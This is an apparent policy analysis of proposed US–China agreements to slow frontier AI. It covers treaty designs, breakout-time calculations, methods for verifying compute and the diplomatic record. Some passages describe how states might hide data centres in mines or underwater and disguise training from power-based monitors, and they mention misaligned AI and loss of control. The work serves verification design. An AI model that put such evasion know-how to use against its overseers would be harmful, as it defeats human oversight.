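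*AI 2040* takes the opposite approach to research from the MIRI draft and would make new ideas public, so that each country can see how far the other has got. In a discussion of the plan, one reader objected that limits on data centres will not prevent a catastrophe if knowledge keeps spreading, and wanted only vetted people to have access. Another replied that *AI 2040* expects the treaty to fall apart eventually. If it does, open research could make the collapse more dangerous, because every country would by then know how to build what the treaty had delayed.

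### Pacing and conditional agreements

IFP's version of pacing would be much narrower. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

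IFP gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any of them. One is an AI finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and another is an AI helping someone make an effective biological weapon with cheap equipment. A third is misaligned AI causing more than a certain amount of damage. A threshold could also depend on how quickly models were improving.

AI might still advance much faster under this plan than it does now. IFP mainly wants to prevent leaps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking from happening every day or week. It gives no estimate of how much time pacing would gain. Some of that time could be lost, because a company that served more customers would earn more money to spend on its next model.

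For now, IFP recommends only preparations. It wants the United States and China to draw up common guidelines, and notes that companies from both countries signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. A treaty based on pacing would also require both governments to accept the same thresholds and show that their companies had moved resources. IFP warns that without better ways to check this, pacing could amount to pausing.

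Governments could also use the same kind of threshold to trigger a stricter response, agreeing today to halt large training runs if a specified danger sign appeared and changing little until then. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty. Such a treaty should be easier to sign than an immediate halt, because a government that considers the danger remote would not expect the halt to take effect. IFP likewise hopes that precise thresholds would let people who disagree about the future compromise.

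But someone has to decide whether the sign has appeared. If both governments must agree that it has, the one gaining ground can refuse. If either can decide alone, the one falling behind can claim that it has. The sign might also appear too late to stop a model from becoming dangerous, or not at all.

Preparing for a halt also takes time. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to find their large chip clusters and move them into monitored facilities. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, so they would grow about 1.7-fold in those 120 days if development continued. To halt quickly when a warning sign appeared, the parties would have to count their chips and train their inspectors beforehand. They would bear that part of the cost of a halt even if they never needed one.

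### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, consider AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the technology's civilian benefits, which they expect to be greater than the military ones. Giving up missiles, by contrast, frees money for schools and hospitals.

Goldstein and Salib propose to remove the reason for racing. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the United States and China could share their best models and neither would fall behind. But each might secretly keep a better model for itself. Goldstein and Salib therefore want to merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI with DeepSeek, and give the merged laboratory so much talent and state funding that nobody could outdo it. It would adapt each model into an American and a Chinese version.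 The two countries would also divide the computing power that runs the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without chips to run it on.

An equal split of this computing power would require a large American concession. If the United States has ten units for every one that China has, each would end up with five and a half.

A joint laboratory gains time only if its managers choose to go slowly. They would have less reason to hurry than competing companies do, but both governments would still want the benefits soon. The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every private company and secret state project. If it slowed down for safety, one of these could overtake it and restart the race.

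Some proposals deal with this by capping everyone else's training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one by Bilge in which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and even that laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would give a multinational consortium the sole right to go above 10²⁴. These laboratories could slow down without being overtaken as long as the caps held, but the caps would erode like any others, and each proposal would need most of the inspections that a halt needs.

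### Objections to each design

| Design | Who must join | How it ends | Time it could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on large training runs and related research | The US and China, then nearly every state | Both powers agree to lift it | Decades |
| Slow, open development | All the major powers | With superintelligence around 2040, or earlier if the treaty collapses | About ten years |
| Pacing of risky automated research | US companies first, then China | The research becomes safe enough to resume | No estimate |
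| Conditional halt | At least the US and China | The danger passes | None until a danger sign appears |
| Joint laboratory | The US and China | No planned end | None unless the laboratory goes slowly |

Pacing and the joint laboratory are the designs most likely to be too weak, since both could leave AI advancing at full speed. The MIRI draft is stricter, but it would leave the world's chips in place. In it, Scher and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days. A country that expelled its inspectors could therefore train a powerful model quickly, though superintelligence would presumably take longer. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, but they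 decided against this because people would also lose the AI they already use.

The MIRI draft is the hardest to sign, because it would end the American lead and bring foreign inspectors into both countries. It is also the most likely to become permanent, because it has no end date and either country can refuse to lift it. A treaty that bans research might make its own conditions harder to meet if officials forbade alignment work that also made models more capable.

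Every design except the weakest forms of pacing would give somebody great power over AI. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see valuable code and data, and the two leading governments could refuse a training run because it belonged to a competitor. Digital keys would be especially tempting to misuse, since a government could threaten to stop a rival's AI development during a trade dispute. IFP wants to avoid creating any regulator that a few companies could use to gain power, but officials who set thresholds and redirect computing power could also favour their friends.

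Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company. That is a good reason to accept some risk of abuse, but it does not justify every power in the draft. Narrower powers and more public scrutiny, which they also suggest, would help. Other countries would still have little protection, because they could recommend changes to the agreement but only the Executive Council could adopt them.

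## Whether cheating could be detected in time

An agreement is safe to join if the other parties can detect a violation and respond to it before the violator gains a decisive advantage. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want warnings to be both early and reliable. How early depends on breakout time, the time that a party breaking the agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. If detection takes D months, the response takes R months and breakout takes B months, the agreement is safe when

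D + R < B.

Inspectors who need a year to find a secret project are fast enough if breakout takes three years, but far too slow if it takes six months.

### What sets breakout time

A country that cheats needs chips, and the more it has hidden, the faster it can train a model. If it secretly kept the weights of a powerful model, it can save time by training that model further instead of starting again. Better algorithms help too. Weights fit on a few hard drives and people can remember algorithms, so inspectors can realistically count only the chips.

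Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. Suppose it takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, and that each H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Then n hidden chips need

B = (10²⁷ × u) / (10¹⁵ × n × a) seconds,

where u is the share of the training that remains to be done and a is the factor by which secret research has reduced the computation.

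| Hidden H100s | Gain from secret research | Training still to do | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | All | 38 months |
| 10,000 | 3-fold | All | 13 months |
| 10,000 | 3-fold | A tenth | 5–6 weeks |
| 100,000 | None | All | 4 months |

If detection takes six months and the response takes three, the agreement is safe in the first two cases and unsafe in the others. A real project would also need chips and time for experiments, so breakout would probably take longer than the times in the table. But if a dangerous model needed only 10²⁶ FLOP, all the times would be a tenth as long.

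In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a slightly different measure, the time a cheating follower needs to overtake a leader that has stopped. In the paper's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake if it cheated from the start. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even at the start of the pause.

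These numbers illustrate the problem and do not predict what China could do. They assume compute doubles every six months even during the pause, so breakout time would shrink more slowly if chip production were capped. Being overtaken may not be decisive either. In the same example, a leader that waits out a three-year pause while the follower cheats is overtaken but still reaches the final level of capability first, because it does research much faster once it restarts. China, as the follower, could not count on recovering this way if the United States cheated.

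### Finding undeclared data centres

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods explains that governments would need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Chips are easiest to locate when they are new. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC does nearly all the advanced packaging, so inspectors at a few factories could record every chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

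Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI has also identified the buildings that house 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. If a million chips are missing, a secret data centre could contain at most roughly that many, though many small owners may hold them instead.

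Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 uses the kind of coolers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In a small test on data centres whose owners were not trying to hide them, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

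Electricity records have similar limits. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably use more than 10 megawatts, and so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would need the local power company's help, and a cheating country could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. They also estimate that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could do ten times as much computation after five years without becoming any easier to detect.

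A government could also build a data center under water or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site with the power of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Its heat would rarely reveal it except in shallow or calm water, but underwater microphones or maintenance ships might. A data center in a mine would be much easier to maintain, and the government could disguise its construction as ordinary mining.

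Spies and whistleblowers can reveal what satellites miss. A large secret project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart think countries could have such methods ready within a year. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign compute the way they already track nuclear material, partly because a deal might be reached before better technology is ready. But governments can't control when someone comes forward, and small projects have fewer people who could.

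Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. If four independent methods each had a 5% chance per month of exposing a site, the chance that at least one did so within six months would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

The real chance of detection would be lower if one precaution, such as putting the site in a mine, defeated several detection methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody hides them. If a government does hide them, nobody can rule out the existence of sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be hard to hide.

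Even a small gap in coverage can therefore be dangerous. The verification plan in *AI 2040* aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute. One per cent of today's chips is about 200,000, enough to train the dangerous model in two months under the assumptions above.

### Checking declared data centres

NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that treaties that count and cap weapons are a poor template for AI agreements, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons. The same chips that run a hospital's software can later train a forbidden model, so verification requires checking how chips are used as well as counting them.

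The simplest option is to require that the chips be switched off, since inspectors can easily confirm that a building draws no power. Scher and colleagues propose this as a fallback for chips that nobody can monitor well enough. Inspectors could also live on site, watch the machines through tamper-proof cameras and question the staff. Governments could do all this today, but it would be slow and intrusive, and inspectors cannot tell what chips are calculating by looking at them.

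Workload classification is an attempt to infer this from outside. Training a model on text usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, whereas customer demand rises and falls during the day. Power readings might therefore be enough to distinguish the two without recording anyone's data. But the difference is shrinking, because in newer training methods the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. A cheat could also vary its power use deliberately to disguise training.

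Re-running samples gives much stronger evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which trusted devices record a short fingerprint of the code, data and model that the chips are using. Only the fingerprints go to the other country. Inspectors later choose some periods at random, and the owner sends the original data from those periods to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard. Computers there check that the data match the fingerprints and test whether the work obeyed the rules, and they tell the inspectors only the verdict. They could also repeat part of the calculation to see whether it gives the declared result.

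Random checking needs few samples. If a company did forbidden work in 2% of the periods, 150 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, however large the data centre was. But the method checks only what the devices have recorded, so inspectors must still make sure that nobody has connected a second cable that bypasses them. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the test must allow for small differences without letting a cheat exploit them.

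The devices that take the fingerprints could be part of the AI chips or separate from them. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets the owner prove what code a chip is running while keeping the data secret. Nobody has shown that it would withstand a determined government that has physical access to the chip. Harack and colleagues think new security features inside chips would take several years to spread, and that other countries could not fully inspect a finished chip without destroying it. Separate devices on the network cables are more promising because older factories can make them, both sides can examine them, and engineers might design and build them within months.

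| Method | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Work for most chips; full tracking only proposed |
| Satellites | Work for large sites that nobody hides |
| Power records | Work for large sites if utilities cooperate |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Work, but unpredictably |
| Inspectors and switching chips off | Possible now |
| Workload classification | Early research |
| Re-running samples | Proposed; no treaty-ready system |
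| Confidential computing | On sale, but unproven against a hostile government |
| New features inside chips | Mostly proposed |
| Devices on network cables | Proposed |
| Neutral data centre | Proposed |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. That would be too late for an agreement in 2027 or 2028 that allowed some kinds of training but not others. A halt would be easier to verify, because inspectors could keep most of the chips switched off.

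IFP's programme of August 2026 is meant to shorten the wait. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the technology, and says that most of the promising ideas have not become working prototypes. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to share test equipment and build a verifiable data centre. Its most useful proposal is a contest in which teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. This would show how well the methods work against people trying to defeat them.

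IFP also mentions AI inspectors, which would read a company's secrets, report only whether the company had broken the rules, and then have their memories wiped. These inspections could be quick and discreet, but both countries would have to trust the AI, and they would be making the agreement partly because they do not know how to build AI they can trust.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, so a country that defeated one would still have to defeat the other five.

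### Inspection and secrets

A data centre may contain a company's most valuable model, its customers' data and, increasingly, military work. Foreign inspectors might steal these secrets or learn how to sabotage the building. According to a 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, one American AI data centre had lost intellectual property to an attack, and an attack on a single component of another could have shut the whole site down for months.

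Some political scientists think arms control is so rare because the openness that proves a country is keeping its promises can also expose its weaknesses. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful, because new tools could let states and companies prove their compliance without revealing their secrets. Harack and colleagues also suggest keeping AI chips away from sensitive military equipment and checking some work only after its secrets have lost value, though this delay would mean that cheating takes longer to detect. Simply exempting military data centres would be worse, because a government could then train the forbidden model there.

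Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that under any such system, each country must still trust the first declaration of how many chips exist, the monitoring devices, and the people who decide whether a result counts as a violation. He is right, but the countries would be trusting a few things that both can examine instead of each other's promises about what happens inside thousands of buildings.

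### Nuclear tests and germ weapons

The United States began Project Vela in 1959, four years before it had a treaty to verify. The Pentagon's research agency paid for seismometers to detect underground nuclear explosions and for satellites to detect explosions in space. In 1963, the Partial Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the first Vela satellites reached orbit a week after it took effect. The treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both countries then moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more.

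The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, largely behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

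Large training runs are more like nuclear tests. They need expensive equipment that few companies can make, and they use enough power for outsiders to notice. But while outsiders can recognise a nuclear explosion, a data centre looks much the same to them whatever its chips are doing. Governments could verify a limit on training runs only with access to the buildings, which they didn't need to verify the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

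Algorithmic research is more like the development of biological weapons. A small team can do it with ordinary equipment and an innocent explanation, and tracking chips will not reveal a better algorithm. The interviews and job tracking in the MIRI draft, along with whistleblowers, might expose a large secret institute, but Biopreparat stayed secret for about 15 years with far more employees than any AI company has researchers. A ban would probably slow research but not stop it, so inspectors should assume that a cheater has better methods than anyone has published.

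Publishing all research, as *AI 2040* proposes, would reduce a secret team's advantage. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* says developers could also learn which practices were dangerous and stop using them. But a secret team could still read the published work and add its own discoveries.

A new algorithm is much less dangerous than a new pathogen until someone uses it to train a large model. This is the best reason to think that an AI agreement will not repeat the history of the Biological Weapons Convention. The reason holds only as long as training a dangerous model takes many thousands of chips.

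### What happens after detection

A warning is not proof. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival will cheat this year, and that the monitoring system catches 80% of cheats but also raises a false alarm in 10% of honest years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is really cheating is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

The other parties would therefore want to inspect the suspicious site before doing anything drastic. If the accused country refused, they would have to act on incomplete evidence or lose more time.

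Past responses to cheating have been slow. In 1983, American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty limiting missile defences. Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2014 and left it in 2019. Delays of five or six years did little harm because neither violation could quickly change the balance of power. With AI, the response might have to come within months.

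The sanctions and export bans in the MIRI draft would hurt a country that depends on imported chips, but they would not stop a data centre that already has what it needs.

The other parties could also respond to cheating by resuming their own AI development, and Gan calculates when this threat would be enough to deter it. In the example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if everyone complies, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1 if its rival catches it and restarts the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. Deterrence can therefore work with quite poor monitoring, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three at that level. The most monitoring that either country would pay for at the start of the pause raises the chance of catching a cheat to only about 49%. Deterrence becomes more expensive as breakout time shrinks,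 and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, deterrence would remain affordable for 31.8 months, which is still shorter than the 60-month pause in *AI 2040*.

A government's threat to restart is also less credible the more it fears AI. In the example, restarting saves the country's share of control over the future, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Development spending and added danger take away 0.8. If the country cared four times as much about survival for its own sake, that loss would rise to 1.4 and the country would do better to keep waiting. A rival that knew this could cheat without fear of a race. Governments that signed because they feared losing control of AI may be the least willing to start racing again.

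Treaty rules could also delay a response. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, required six months' notice before a party could leave. In Gan's example, after two years of the pause, a cheater needs only 5.7 months to overtake the leader. An AI agreement would therefore have to let the other parties resume development as soon as they confirmed a serious violation.

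The remaining option is to stop the cheat by force, through sabotage or bombing. This threat is credible against a small state without nuclear weapons. Against the United States or China, it has the same weaknesses as mutual assured AI malfunction, and doubtful evidence weakens it further, because few leaders would risk nuclear war over a building that might be an ordinary data centre. Covert sabotage is a more credible threat, but it might gain only a few months.

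The most credible threat against a nuclear power that cheats is to restart the race. That threat could protect a government that mainly fears being overtaken. But if the cheating country is about to build a superintelligence that nobody can control, it does not help for a second country to race to build one too.

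## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Even if inspectors could verify a slowdown, both governments would have to agree to it. Their willingness depends on whether an agreement would serve each country's interests, whether its leaders believe it would, and whether domestic politics would let them act. Since 2023, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for serious incidents and to keep humans involved in some military decisions, but none of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

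### What each country would gain

In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) argues that cooperation would serve the United States even if its leaders cared only about Americans. He thinks a race could end in a loss of control or a preventive attack by China or Russia. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

These are good reasons to avoid a race but weaker reasons to sign an agreement, because the United States would also have to believe that China would keep it.

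China's interests are harder to judge. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay several months behind for as long as the agreement lasted, but it would be safe from an American superintelligence in the meantime. It would gain more if the United States also relaxed its chip controls, but that would make the agreement harder for Washington to accept.

Smaller agreements ask less of both sides. In his September essay, as Kumari summarises it, Amodei listed several possible levels of cooperation:

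- a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI
- tests of models for acute risks
- a global body that sets standards
- a limit on how fast AI may improve itself
- a substantial limit on the overall rate of development.

He thought the last would be much harder than the others because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. He wanted any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so limited that cheating would not give the violator an existential military advantage. So far, the two governments have agreed only to measures at the easy end of this range.

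### The diplomatic record

American and Chinese officials shared a stage at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and agreed to open a channel on AI. Officials used it once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, when the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. The two presidents made more progress in Lima that November, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

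Under Trump, AI became part of the trade negotiations. A summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to a Board of Trade. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a dialogue on AI, which Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as the first under the trade consultation mechanism. Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the White House then announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The announcement did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

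The White House calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about AI that far exceeds humans. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two agreements and calls the subject artificial intelligence.

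Experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to cover accidents that cross borders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested the governments might use it if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

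The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* reports that on the same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the talks as technical and a "work in progress", with nothing to announce.

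Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent described a more specific understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

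Officials had also scheduled a formal second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from Taiwan's United Daily News. Scheduling the round does not establish that it took place or achieved anything. The results American officials had announced by then came from the presidents' meeting.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed about AI |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | To open a channel for talks |
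| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By American accounts, human involvement in major military operations, and unspecified "guardrails" |

The arrangement has some practical value. A government that makes its companies report incidents will know more about the dangers. A slowdown would also require officials on both sides who know each other and can check alarming reports quickly. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

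Tying AI talks to trade brings them the attention of senior officials, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could end the talks. The present trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What American leaders and voters want

Trump's position has changed less than the word "guardrails" suggests. At the Shenzhen summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it". When he announced the guardrails at a press conference, he also promised to keep pushing for new data centres. He seems willing to agree on how governments use AI and respond to accidents, but not on how fast companies may develop it.

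His officials set the same limit. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supports the dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Before the talks began, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. After Shenzhen, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. Bessent, the main American negotiator on AI, therefore sees the lead as a source of safety and has little reason to offer a slowdown.

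At home, the administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Better controls and audits do not slow AI development, though they might make a future agreement easier to verify.

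Some people in the AI industry want governments to do more. In an open letter in July 2026, employees asked only for help developing tools for pacing AI, which a government could give without deciding to use them. The letter shows that worry about the pace of AI extends well beyond outside critics, but the signers are not a random sample of their colleagues.

The American public is more cautious than the president. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, paid for a survey the same year in which 64% said either that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable or that it should never be built. Neither question was about a treaty with China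 or about slowing down while China carried on, so both results probably overstate support for a unilateral slowdown.

Voters also care about AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, mostly because of local problems such as noise and pollution. Their opposition could slow American AI a little without any agreement, but it gives a president no obvious reason to negotiate with Beijing.

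Some members of Congress want a much stronger policy. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The administration's party has moved the other way, and opponents can easily portray cooperation as weakness. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he discussed international regulation with two Chinese scientists at the Capitol.

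### What Chinese leaders want

In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This sounds close to the concerns of people who fear superintelligence, but Xi did not propose a limit on how fast AI is developed, and a government can insist on human control while developing AI as fast as it can.

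Washington and Beijing also disagree about the forum. In September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so a negotiation that began at the UN would probably fail early. The two powers could still settle the main terms between themselves first and invite other countries to join later.

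The response to Amodei's proposal shows how hard it will be to separate safety from rivalry. Chinese experts told Global Times that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. They had some reason to think so, since Amodei's plan would keep advanced chips from China during the negotiations. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, has objected in general terms to closed blocs and ideological barriers in AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*.

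Chinese officials have an obvious interest in calling chip controls unfair, and would do so even if nobody worried about superintelligence. But American policy makes their complaint easy to believe. The first line of the 2025 White House AI plan describes a race for "global dominance". A participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. In 2026, Washington announced new limits on rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries protested.

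Washington could find out how much of China's interest in safety is sincere by offering it chips in exchange for limits on AI development. American policy was moving in the opposite direction in November, when Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

Chinese elites also disagree among themselves. Writing in 2024, Brakel named the science minister, Yin Hejun, and the computer scientist Zhu Songchun as leading opponents of restraint. He placed Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who chaired the state's expert committee on AI governance, on the other side. Xi sent Yao a letter of praise that June and raised AI risk at a major party meeting in July. Brakel concluded that the cautious side seemed to be winning. This was reasonable at the time, but a letter of praise is weak evidence of what Xi would give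 up, and China has released many stronger models since.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China is not trying to build superintelligence, Beijing would give up less than Americans assume by agreeing not to build it. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence. The Transformer article collects much of the evidence for this view.

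China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to make up for an ageing population. The latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state's planning commission compares AI to electricity and the steam engine, which many countries used at once, rather than to a weapon that one country might monopolise.

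The Chinese government's behaviour fits these documents. It has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious national effort to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its share offering, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Yao and Zhu, also doubt that larger language models are enough for general intelligence, which they think will need a body that can act in the physical world.

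Other evidence points towards a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese companies may spend less because they have fewer chips and less revenue, rather than because they want AGI less. Public documents also would not reveal a secret project.

On balance, the evidence suggests that China's leaders want AI mainly for economic growth and have not organised the country around reaching superintelligence first. But Chinese companies have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier without a national project, so they might reach dangerous capabilities soon after American companies do, whatever the government's aims. The government could also change its mind quickly if an American company seemed close to superintelligence.

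A government that does not expect superintelligence soon has little to lose by promising not to build it, but it also has little reason to accept inspectors in its data centres, which can make an agreement harder to reach. In the formal models of a pause, one unconvinced government can be enough to keep both racing.

### Who promoted the idea of a race

Companies and investors did much to persuade Washington that it was in a race. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that rules on technologies such as facial recognition could let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of a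 California bill on safety testing used the same argument in 2024, and OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan.

Many of these people stood to gain from being believed. Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI and won large defence contracts. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that buys shares in companies likely to profit from the build-up. The article also lists groups that were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks and helped to shape Biden's export controls. One of them, Open Philanthropy, has since changed its name and is now Transformer's main funder.

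China is a serious competitor in AI, and a claim about its ambitions can be true even if someone profits from it. But advocates of the race often took evidence that China wanted advanced AI to mean that its government was rushing towards superintelligence. The public evidence does not support that conclusion. If American leaders act on it, they may give China a reason to start racing towards superintelligence.

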